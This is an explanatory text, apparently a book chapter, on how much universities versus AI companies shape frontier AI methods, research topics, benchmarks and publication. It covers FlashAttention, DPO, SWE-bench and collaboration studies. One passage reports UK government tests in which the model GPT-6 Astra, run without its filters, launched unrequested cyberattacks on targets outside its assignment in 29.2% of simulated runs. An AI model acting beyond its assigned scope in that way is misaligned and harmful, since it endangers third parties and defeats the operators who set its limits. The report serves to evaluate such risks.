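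A week after California sued, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to limit their models' capabilities until they can understand and monitor AI better. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that Altman endorsed the idea. He had already endorsed slowing down in September, so the suit can't explain his support, though it may have made the proposal more urgent.

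Powers that governments haven't used probably still affect how companies test and document their models, because regulators and courts might plausibly act in those areas. They are less likely to affect the pace of development, because the president has promised American companies that he won't slow them down.

Congress may put more pressure on them from 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to issue subpoenas. Democrats plan to ask how Nvidia's most advanced chips ended up in China, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Congressional committees can demand documents without the president's consent, but a law to slow frontier development would need either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

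## Where the methods inside frontier models come from

AlexNet is a single case from 2012, so it can't show who supplies methods today. A current frontier model combines dozens of techniques, many of them published, so one can list the techniques in a well-documented model and look up who invented each. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this for two models in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. His own question was whether governments could slow AI progress by capping the computing power that researchers may use.

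### The parts of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. Both were leading open models when they came out, and their developers had described the training in detail. He also reviewed the papers on three earlier models that these two build on. An innovation qualified only if a developer had used it or had cited it as the inspiration for something the developer used, which avoids the main weakness of citation counts.

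For each innovation, he read the original paper and estimated the total number of operations used to train all the researchers' models, including those trained only to test a single component. He also estimated the hardware capacity, or how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform together. For Google's Transformer, for example, training all the models in the paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100.

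His main finding is that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Eight GPUs is about the most an academic typically has, so a well-equipped university group could in principle have developed the other half.

That is probably too generous to universities. Barnett's appendix gives a hardware capacity for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and 14 of those fit within eight H100s. Of the 13 with no capacity listed, nine each took more than 6 × 10²² operations. Eight H100s would need over three months to do that many at full speed, and chips rarely run at full speed.

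Experiments are also getting bigger. Among innovations that used a non-negligible amount of compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of such an experiment nearly doubles annually. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

The other quarter of the catalogue used almost no operations. Most of these innovations are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some, such as methods for spreading work across thousands of chips, still need a lot of hardware. Nvidia and its partners tested one such method on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

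Barnett notes that he counted only the experiments reported in successful papers, so finding these methods took more resources than he estimated. He also left out most of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in a much larger model, which few academics could fund on their own.

Developers also tend to cite themselves, which inflates the companies' share. Five of the 17 innovations he found for DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. He could study only the pre-training of open models.

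### Who invented the parts

The appendix labels each innovation "academic" or "industry". Barnett doesn't report totals by sector, so the counts below are this reference's own.

| Type of innovation | Academic | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (the model's design) | 1 | 7 |
| Data and tokenization (choosing text and splitting it into pieces) | 2 | 2 |
| Efficiency of each training step | 2 | 5 |
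| Scaling laws (how to divide compute between model size and data) | 0 | 2 |
| Training across many chips | 1 | 8 |
| Training procedure | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **7** | **29** |

The labels hide mixed teams. At least four of the 36 papers had authors from both universities and companies:

- DataComp-LM, on selecting training data, which Barnett labels academic
- LLM.int8(), on using less precise numbers to save memory, by researchers at the University of Washington, Meta and Hugging Face
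- PTD-P, the method tested on the equivalent of 480 H100s, by Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft
- ZeRO-Offload, on moving part of the training work off the GPU, by Microsoft and the University of California, Merced

If those are counted separately, at most six innovations came from universities alone and at most 26 from companies alone. Checking each paper's affiliations would probably turn up more mixed teams, since students often do research as company interns.

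An earlier study, *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023), had a similar result. It traced the innovations in the ten largest publicly documented language models up to June 2023 to the companies that introduced them. Google's innovations were the most widely adopted, and OpenAI's were adopted about a third as often. But the study credits Google with LayerNorm, a technique for keeping training stable. One of the LayerNorm paper's three authors was Hinton, who was by then at both Google and Toronto, so the paper could also be counted as university work.

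The academic innovations in Barnett's catalogue also came to require more computing power. Five of the seven date from 2014 to 2022, and each used the equivalent of three H100s or fewer. Of the two most recent, a method from Berkeley for handling very long texts ran on the equivalent of 400 H100s, and DataComp-LM took more than 10²³ operations. So academics can still contribute to pre-training, but the latest examples depended on far more computing power than most academics have.

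Simply counting methods gives the Transformer the same weight as a method for deleting duplicate lines of text. A university method's influence depends on what it changed and how soon somebody else would have found it.

### FlashAttention

Attention is the part of a language model that relates words to one another. For every word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word), the model calculates a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares each word's query with every word's key to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the model uses these weights to average the values. With N words, that takes

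S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV,

where Q, K and V hold all the queries, keys and values, and S and P are tables with N rows and N columns. A passage of 1,024 words gives tables with about a million entries each, and doubling the length quadruples them.

In *FlashAttention* (2022), Dao, Fu and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo pointed out that many approximations of attention used fewer operations but didn't save any time, because the chip was spending much of its time moving data. People had assumed that the arithmetic made attention slow.

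A GPU has a large main memory and a tiny, faster memory beside its processors. On Nvidia's A100, the main memory holds 40 to 80 gigabytes and transfers up to 2 terabytes a second. The fast memory totals about 20 megabytes and transfers around 19 terabytes a second. Standard attention calculates S, writes it to main memory, and reads it back to calculate P. It then writes P to main memory and reads it back to calculate O, and the processors sit idle during the transfers of these huge tables.

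FlashAttention never writes either table to main memory. It divides Q, K and V into blocks small enough for the fast memory and does the work on each block there, a technique called tiling. Tiling is difficult because softmax divides every weight by the total for its whole row, which the chip can't compute until it has processed every block.

The solution is to keep running totals and correct the result as each block arrives. Suppose one word is comparing itself with four others. Before the division, their weights are 1, 3, 4 and 2, and their values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The usual method adds up the weights to get 10, and then calculates

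(1 × 10 + 3 × 20 + 4 × 30 + 2 × 40) / 10 = 27.

With tiling, the chip loads the first two words and records a total weight of 4 and a weighted sum of 70. It then loads the other two, which add 6 and 200, bringing the totals to 10 and 270. The answer is again 270 / 10 = 27, but the chip never had to hold all four weights at once. The real program also tracks the largest score so far and rescales the totals whenever a larger one appears, because the weights are exponentials and could otherwise become too large for the computer to represent.

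The second half of each training step, which calculates how to adjust the model's weights, normally requires the stored table P. FlashAttention instead recalculates pieces of P as needed, which adds arithmetic but greatly reduces the time spent waiting for memory. In a test on a medium-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-2, it used 13% more operations but cut traffic to main memory from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

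With the university method, training a small GPT-2 on eight A100s took 2.7 days, compared with 9.5 days using the popular Hugging Face software and 4.7 days using Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The comparison with Megatron-LM is fairer, because a frontier company would already have been using something like it. Training with the university method was about 1.7 times as fast as with Megatron-LM.

Companies had good reason to adopt FlashAttention because it gives the same answer as ordinary attention, so a developer could swap it in without risking a worse model. According to its inventors' list, *FlashAttention adoption*, it was added within six months to the core code of PyTorch, a free software library widely used to build AI models. PyTorch (2023) introduced a standard attention function in March of that year. It uses both FlashAttention and a method called memory-efficient attention, according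 to PyTorch's *Out of the box acceleration and memory savings*. In January 2024, PyTorch (2024) switched to FlashAttention-2, which roughly doubled the function's speed.

Developers who used PyTorch could benefit from Stanford's work on *FlashAttention* without reading the paper. That work also drew on industry, since it started from Nvidia's code and had funding from several companies as well as public bodies. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) was a joint project of researchers at Princeton, Georgia Tech, Meta, Nvidia and two smaller companies, and PyTorch has built on their version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

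### Direct Preference Optimization

Barnett left out post-training, which includes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Researchers at Stanford and the CZ Biohub, a non-profit research institute, developed DPO, and it simplified how companies use human preferences to train models.

In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to get higher scores. A penalty keeps the main model from changing too much from its starting version. This process requires several models at once and is often unstable.

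Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. They began with a known result. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the best model the usual method could reach is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y|x) is the probability after training. β sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting from the starting model. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is impractical to calculate because it requires summing over every possible answer.

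They then turned the formula round to get the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

So the reward for an answer depends on Z(x) and on how much more likely the trained model is to give that answer than the starting model was. In a standard model of human choice, the chance that somebody prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, much as Arena's voting formula depends only on the difference between two ratings. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and subtracting one reward from the other cancels it.

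That leaves a loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = −log σ( β log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − β log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)] ),

where a is the answer people preferred, b is the one they rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Everything in it comes from the model being trained and a copy of the starting model.

At the start of training the two models are the same, so both logarithms are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The expression in brackets is then log 4, σ is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. If training had done the opposite, σ would be 0.2 and the loss 1.61. Training adjusts the model most on the pairs it ranks wrongly.

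In tests of summarization, dialogue and controlling the tone of film reviews, DPO did at least as well as the usual method. The largest models tested had 6 billion parameters, so companies still had to find out whether DPO worked on bigger ones.

Meta used DPO in post-training Llama 3. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) trace DPO's path through the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 and list more than half a dozen variants that researchers proposed. They also describe how much work it took to make the method work outside the laboratory. During Olmo 3's development, one model performed worse than another before DPO but much better after it, so engineers couldn't choose the best version of each step separately. Some models also began introducing themselves as ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

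Academic researchers can still find cheap ways to improve post-training. In one study, researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 76.0% on a set of school mathematics problems. Its score fell to 70.3% when they trained it to imitate answers from a 3-billion-parameter model. It rose to 81.5% when they instead used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of an even smaller model. The difference in quality between the two answers seems to matter more than how good the better one is.

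Companies haven't disclosed how much their most advanced closed models rely on DPO. DPO probably isn't how those models learned to reason, because that typically takes large-scale reinforcement learning.

### The Transformer came from Google

FlashAttention and DPO made things companies already did more efficient or simpler, but the Transformer changed what companies built. Earlier language models mostly processed text one word at a time. The Transformer uses attention to process a whole passage at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. FlashAttention and the large language models it speeds up both exist because of that design.

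The experiments behind the Transformer were cheap, so cost can't explain why it came from Google. But Google employed many of the people who might have had the idea. It also had more to gain, because the Transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes. A professor who could only train small models would have had less reason to think the design was important.

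Academics supplied an essential component of these models. In *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n²) Memory*, Rabe and Staats (2021) credit attention to a 2015 paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Montreal's Yoshua Bengio. Others had added attention to older networks before Google's researchers built a whole network around it, so a company chose the direction in which the academic work was developed.

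### How much time the university versions saved

In December 2021, five and a half months before *FlashAttention*, Rabe and Staats at Google published a way to calculate attention in blocks with running totals. For a passage of 16,384 tokens, the method cut the extra memory needed to run a model by a factor of 59.

Their method was meant to reduce memory use, and it did not make attention faster. In training, it was about a third slower for long passages. They had designed it for Google's own chips, on which the speeds of memory and arithmetic were already well balanced. Dao and colleagues made attention faster by reducing the number of times the chip had to fetch data.

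The basic trick predates both groups' work. *Online normalizer calculation for softmax* (2018) showed how to calculate softmax's total in a single pass, which reduces memory traffic. After publishing their first draft, Rabe and Staats learned that another team had delayed the division in the same way in 2019.

Without the Stanford group, somebody would probably have found a fast version before long, because the ingredients were public and Google had most of the answer. But the ingredients had been public for years and nobody had combined them, even though doing so would have saved money for companies that were spending heavily on training. PyTorch offered another memory-efficient method alongside FlashAttention in March 2023, which suggests that a substitute might have arrived within ten months, although its programmers could by then learn from the Stanford code. A reasonable guess is that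 the Stanford group saved the field about a year, though it could easily have been six months or two years.

The effect on the pace of AI was smaller. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a method that makes training 1.7 times as fast equals about six months of ordinary progress. Developers would have had this advantage for about a year, until the substitute appeared. The speedup could also be different for frontier models than for a small GPT-2, because attention takes up a different share of the computation.

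DPO probably saved less time. In the same month, *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), by Google researchers, presented another method that learns from human preferences without the usual reinforcement learning. The paper also described it as simpler, easier to tune and less computationally demanding. If the Stanford group had never published, developers would still have had a similar tool at once, though perhaps a less effective one. DPO's main effect may have been to let small teams without experience in reinforcement learning train models on human preferences.

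These two cases can't stand for all university methods, because both addressed problems that many people in companies were trying to solve, which makes rival discoveries likely. A company may also have had one of these methods earlier and kept it secret, in which case the university saved that company no time.

### What closed companies hide

The leading closed companies keep their training code secret, so outsiders can't make a catalogue like Barnett's for their best models or see which academic methods the companies tried and rejected. Epoch AI estimates that most of AI companies' compute spending goes to experiments, so much of what these companies know about what works, and what fails at scale, may never appear in a paper.

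Ideas do leak out of frontier AI companies, often within months. Researchers change jobs and talk to one another, and outsiders reconstruct methods from the little that a company reveals. Knowing that something is possible also helps rivals decide where to put their effort. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies followed within months with reasoning models of their own, sometimes using several times less compute.

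But even when methods leak, outsiders still have to pay for expensive experiments. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they can copy from the leaders. The leaders can copy too. Epoch AI notes that large AI companies still follow the academic literature. Academics who publish give these companies the whole method at once, while the companies reveal only hints of their own methods. Secrecy therefore shifts influence towards companies, even when a secret lasts only a few months.

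### Whether this route is closing

Most academics are losing the chance to contribute new model designs to frontier AI. If the median pre-training innovation needs 1,000 H100s in 2028, a group with eight will have less than a hundredth of what it needs. Companies will also decide which of the academics' small experiments to test at larger scale. But the 2028 figure extends a trend in the compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Barnett expects that people with less compute would stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for methods that take less compute to develop.

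Academics should still be able to do some kinds of this work. Proving that a faster way of doing the same mathematics is correct takes no large training run, and Dao and colleagues did much of their testing on a single A100. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), which surveys many methods for making attention more efficient, gives no sign that such gains are ending, since it still treats memory access as the bottleneck on typical hardware. Post-training has also needed much less compute than pre-training, though that may change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning.

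Automated research could be a more serious threat to academic influence than cost. A company that owns the best models can use them, including ones nobody outside has yet, to write code, run experiments and look for improvements. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change in the next few years. According to Amodei, it was already changing in September.

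Academics can use AI to do research too, but automation still reduces the value of finding a method first. The professor in the earlier example found her method a year before a company would have. If AI lets the company search three times as fast, it would have found the method in four months, and her influence on the pace of AI falls by two-thirds. If it searches ten times as fast, she saves the company just over five weeks.

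A company's automated researchers work on the goals it gives them, and most of those goals are likely to concern making its models more capable or cheaper. A university group that works on something else, such as a design whose reasoning people can inspect, has less reason to fear that a company will find its method first.

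## Who chooses the research questions

Companies are least likely to overtake university groups that study different questions from theirs. Academics' papers partly show whether they do this, since they record topics, co-authors and funders. Several teams have counted these across tens of thousands of papers. They find that academics and companies study increasingly similar topics, but the counts don't show who is following whom.

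### Papers that companies pay for

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* examined the funding statements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no declared funding.

Companies may fund people whose work would have attracted attention anyway. The type of funding also explains only 1.8% of the variation in citations between papers. The researchers put it at 13.3% because they treated the correlation of 0.133 as the share of variation, when they should have squared it.

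They also report that 12% of company-funded papers have a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other outside funding. These percentages are each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. Doubling the size of a group by adding similar papers usually much less than doubles its h-index, so the calculation favours the company-funded group, which had one-fifth as many papers.

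The evidence that company-funded research is insular is also weak. Company-funded papers cite one another about two percentage points more than average, but by the same measure, papers with other funding and unfunded papers cite their own groups even more. The subjects also differ little. Company-funded papers direct 77% of their citations to ten fields, compared with 75% for papers with other funding and 72% for unfunded ones. Company funding is associated with more attention, but these figures give little reason to think that it changes what people study. The figures also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

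### How close the topics have become

Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research*, looked at the topics directly. They took 17,783 papers from three language-processing conferences between 2000 and 2022 and trained a model to pick out the methods, tools, datasets and metrics in each. They then counted how often academic and company papers mentioned each item in a given year, and compared the two lists by cosine similarity:

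sim(A, C) = Σ aₖcₖ / (√Σaₖ² · √Σcₖ²),

where aₖ and cₖ are the numbers of academic and company mentions of item k. Suppose there are only three methods. If companies mention them 8, 2 and 0 times and academics 4, 1 and 0 times, the proportions are identical and the similarity is 1. If academics mention them 1, 2 and 4 times, it is 0.32.

The similarity rose gradually over the two decades and fastest after 2018, when language models such as Google's BERT spread. Sample size could explain some of that rise, because both groups published far more in later years, and the noisier counts from the smaller early samples lower the similarity. Academics were still the main source of ideas, judging by citations. More than half the citations in company papers went to purely academic work, although that share had been falling since 2013.

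The largest shift came after 2022. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks topics at five venues from 2017 to 2025 and finds that their ranking changed abruptly at all five. At a language-processing venue, papers on large language models rose from almost none to about 445 in 2025. Machine translation, once the leading topic, had peaked around 2019.

Software-engineering academics moved into research based on language models largely without company partners. *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) reports that companies were involved in 20.5% of research papers at ICSE, a leading software-engineering conference, before language models arrived and 19.3% afterwards. In the later period, companies were involved in 23.4% of the papers based on language models and 16.9% of the rest. Of the later papers,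 45% of those with company involvement were based on language models, compared with 35% of those without.

Academics and companies can do different work on the same topic. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, scored the same conference papers and 25,305 American patents by how unusual their combinations of methods, tools, datasets and metrics were. Academic work scored as more novel, especially in patents, while companies had an advantage in datasets. However, an unusual combination may not be useful to anyone else.

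### Who works with whom

If companies steered academics through joint projects, one might expect more joint papers as companies grew more dominant. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, looked for this in 127,065 AI preprints (papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review) from 2021 to 2025. Larger teams are more likely to include both kinds of author by chance, so they compared the actual share of joint papers with the share that random teams would produce. Leaving aside authors of other kinds, a random team of k people includes both with probability

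P = 1 − pₐᵏ − p꜀ᵏ,

where pₐ and p꜀ are the proportions of academic and company authors. If 70% of authors are academics and 30% work for companies, 83% of five-person teams would be mixed. If only 20% of papers are really joint, the ratio of actual to expected is 0.24.

Maganur and Kejriwal see a deepening institutional divide between academia and industry. The monthly ratio of actual collaboration between the two to the amount expected under random mixing was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37. Reassigning papers with unclear affiliations, using hand-checked samples of 50 a year, raised it to between 0.33 and 0.47. The low ratio is weak evidence of a deepening divide, because people mostly write with colleagues and any field would probably fall short of random mixing. The trend is more informative. With the unclear papers reassigned, the share of preprints that were joint work stayed roughly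 flat, at about 27% in 2021 and 28% in 2025.

At two older general conferences, the share of papers written jointly by industry and academia rose until about 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, identified 1,919 such papers among 20,549 from 2010 to 2023. They conclude from first authorship that academics mainly lead these collaborations. In computer science, however, the first author is usually whoever did most of the work, often a student, and a company supervisor may have chosen the question.

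Teams that mix university and company researchers seem to adopt company habits. *Towards Industrial Convergence* compares how teams treat papers and code, using about 9,250 papers with published code. University-only teams kept their own practices, while mixed teams worked more like company teams and had more success with both papers and code. An ambitious academic could reasonably conclude that working as companies do leads to success, though companies may also choose partners who were already likely to succeed.

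### What would show who led

Cosine similarity can't be used to tell whether academics or companies lead, because it is the same whichever order the two lists are compared in. A better test compares papers from different years. If academic papers from 2019 had a similarity of 0.7 with company papers from 2020, but company papers from 2019 had a similarity of only 0.5 with academic papers from 2020, that would suggest academics moved first.

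Zhao and his colleagues matched academic papers from 2009 and 2014 with the most similar earlier company papers. Most of the matches were about machine translation, and the researchers took this partly as a sign that industrial demand was pulling academic research along. But because they searched only earlier company papers, they could only find cases in which companies came first.

Even a proper comparison of publication dates could mislead, because a company may work on something for years before publishing it, if it ever does, while an academic can post a preprint within weeks. Both may also be responding to cheaper chips or a new dataset. The most convincing evidence would come from a sudden change that affects only one side, such as a company unexpectedly closing a research group. If the group's academic partners then changed topics and similar academics elsewhere did not, the company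 had probably been leading the choice of topics.

The sudden change after 2022 comes closest to such a shock. The ranking of topics at all five venues changed soon after a company released ChatGPT, so companies very probably led academics to study it. But academics can still ask their own questions about it, such as whether ChatGPT is politically biased.

### Tests as targets

Academics can also set a research question for companies by publishing a benchmark. Once rival companies report scores on the same benchmark, each has a reason to raise its own score, and the academics who wrote the benchmark have decided what counts as improvement.

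Academics write most AI benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed several hundred benchmark papers, of which 230 had only academic authors, 186 had authors from both universities and companies, and 33 had only company authors. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) finds that the number of new benchmarks surged in 2023 and that they kept appearing at a high rate through 2025.

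Very few new AI benchmarks become targets for the industry. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) identifies 6,181 papers whose main contribution was a new benchmark, dataset or testing environment for evaluating AI. In October 2026, two prominent indexes of the tests the industry follows, run by Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, listed 106 tests between them.

Companies largely decide which tests get attention. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) examines what OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported about their models. The companies concentrated on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and common sense. They less often used specialised safety tests such as BBQ, which measures social bias, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Academics helped write both, so a shortage of academic safety tests does not explain the companies' choice.

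Industry can also influence academic researchers. Ahmed told MIT Sloan that if industry's benchmarks prevail, postdoctoral researchers are more likely to follow industry's lead than to think differently.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench

SWE-bench is probably the best recent example of an academic test that companies adopted. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), most of them at Princeton, created it with support from the US National Science Foundation and the software company Oracle. They collected 2,294 problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the original code, and has to fix the code. The test then runs the checks that the human fix made pass, along with others that already passed, to make sure the model hasn't broken anything else. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96%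 of the problems.

SWE-bench appealed to companies because it could be marked automatically. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition promoted its programming agent, Devin, with a SWE-bench score of about 14%. That August OpenAI (2024) announced a corrected version in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. It had asked 93 programmers to check 1,699 of the problems and discarded 68% based on their answers, mostly because the description was too vague or the checks could reject a correct solution. OpenAI worked with the original team and kept 500 problems. It wanted a reliable test partly for its safety framework, which treated the ability to do software work unaided as a warning sign.

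Anthropic, Google and others then reported their scores on OpenAI's version. By November 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 81%.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the test no longer measured coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole test, had checks that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote correct code without having seen the answers might therefore score no higher than about 84%, unless its solutions happened to match what the faulty checks expected. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score could partly reflect memorization.

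OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a test from Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. OpenAI was one of the companies competing on these tests, so it had an interest in which one the industry used. But Epoch AI also rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on 3 September, according to its page on the test.

Academics at Princeton wrote the coding test SWE-bench with mostly public support. OpenAI then corrected it, made it the industry standard and later led the way in abandoning it. The Princeton group's choices still mattered throughout, as nearly half the problems in OpenAI's version come from one web-programming project, Django, which the group picked in 2023.

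### Examiners outside universities

Other organisations now run several of the tests that frontier companies care most about.

| Test | Who writes it | Who pays | Who decides when to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Princeton-led academics, then OpenAI | US government and Oracle, then OpenAI | In practice, the companies that report scores |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, with professional mathematicians | Mainly OpenAI | Epoch AI |
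| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit | Donors | ARC Prize Foundation |
| AI Security Institute evaluations | A UK government body | UK taxpayers | The institute |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them secret. Many of the problem-writers are university mathematicians, so academics still supply the questions even though Epoch AI runs the test. Epoch AI's non-profit status doesn't by itself make it independent, since OpenAI funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this funding only in December 2024, after it had first published the test.

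Epoch AI, a non-profit, also made mistakes, but it had the staff to correct them. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The best score on the hardest tier had been about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

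ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar game-like environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores for the same model on the same day. Astra got 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used memory-management features OpenAI had designed. OpenAI said its model had saturated the test, but the foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, and it can insist on this because it has no product to sell.

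The AI Security Institute has access to unreleased models with their safeguards turned off, which neither universities nor most non-profits can count on. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the institute tested Astra before release without OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

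Universities still write most published tests, but other organisations now do some of the work of testing AI models. A frontier test soon stops being useful, and once its questions are public they can end up in training data. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites an investigation that found many widely used tests to be years old, so their questions are more likely to be in training data. Somebody has to continually write new questions, keep them private and negotiate access to models. Academics get more credit for publishing a new test than for maintaining an old one, so an organisation with permanent staff is better placed to do this work.

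### Whether tests redirect effort

This history can be read as evidence that tests change what companies work on. Scores on the coding test SWE-bench rose from 2% to about 81% in two years, although on different versions of the test. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. *Benchmarking is Broken* mentions reports that companies spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI. Few customers need a model that solves abstract puzzles, so companies must have spent some of that money because of the test itself.

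Companies may instead adopt tests that suit plans they have already made. OpenAI published its own coding test, HumanEval, in 2021, and programmers were paying for AI coding assistants before SWE-bench existed. Customers wanted agents that repair whole projects, so companies would almost certainly have built them even without SWE-bench. Scores on the test would also rise rapidly if models were improving at everything.

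Researchers could test whether a benchmark redirected companies' effort by looking for uneven progress. SWE-bench covers only Python, so if it redirected effort, models should have improved more at repairing Python projects than at equally hard repairs in other languages. But Python is popular enough for companies to favour it anyway, so faster progress in Python would not be enough to show that SWE-bench was the cause.

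For SWE-bench, the second reading better explains why companies pursued coding, while the first may partly explain how. SWE-bench rewards a model that can find its way around a large project, whereas a test of short functions only requires a few good lines. The Princeton group probably made working on large projects the common goal somewhat sooner than it would otherwise have been. The limited use of safety tests suggests that academics have much less power to set a goal that companies don't already want.

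### What an interface hides

Academics who can use a model only through a company's interface can measure what it does, but they can't look inside it to see whether it worked out an answer or memorized it. They also can't search the training data for their own test questions.

Academic researchers may not know whether they are testing a model's abilities or its safeguards. The public version of OpenAI's Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so a professor who tests it learns about the safeguards rather than what the model could do without them. The AI Security Institute could test those abilities directly.

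Companies can also change or withdraw a model in the middle of a study. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. The researchers could measure the change, but they couldn't see what OpenAI had altered. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes how, in March 2023, OpenAI gave a few days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about a hundred papers. OpenAI later chose to let researchers keep using it.

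Dependence on access also affects which questions academics ask. A student with a few months and a small budget can finish a study of how a company's model answers 1,000 prompts, but she can't study which training examples led to those answers. She can study the second question on a model with published weights and training data, but that model will usually be weaker and may have learned differently from the company's.

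## Who decides what gets published

A researcher who can't look inside a company's model depends on what the company publishes about it. For about a decade, academics influenced what companies chose to publish. Companies followed academic publishing habits, largely because they wanted to hire academics.

AI researchers usually post a public preprint as soon as a paper is ready, often with the code, and submit it to a conference such as NeurIPS, where other researchers review it within a few months. Researchers who work for a company usually need its permission to publish. Conference reviewers can reject a paper that leaves out too much, but they never see papers that a company has held back.

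Companies agreed to let their researchers publish partly to help with recruiting. Apple was known for its secrecy, but in October 2016 it hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, to lead its AI research, and that December he announced that Apple would let its researchers publish. Good papers also made a company look like a leader in the field, which impressed customers and investors. And companies gained ideas from outsiders who built on their papers. After Google described the Transformer in 2017, thousands of people it didn't pay worked on improving the design, and Google could use whatever they published.

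Publishing openly made business sense as long as rivals couldn't earn much from the papers. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, a competitor could turn a published method into a better-selling product within months. Publishing still had its benefits, but companies now stood to lose much more money by doing it.

### Journals and conferences

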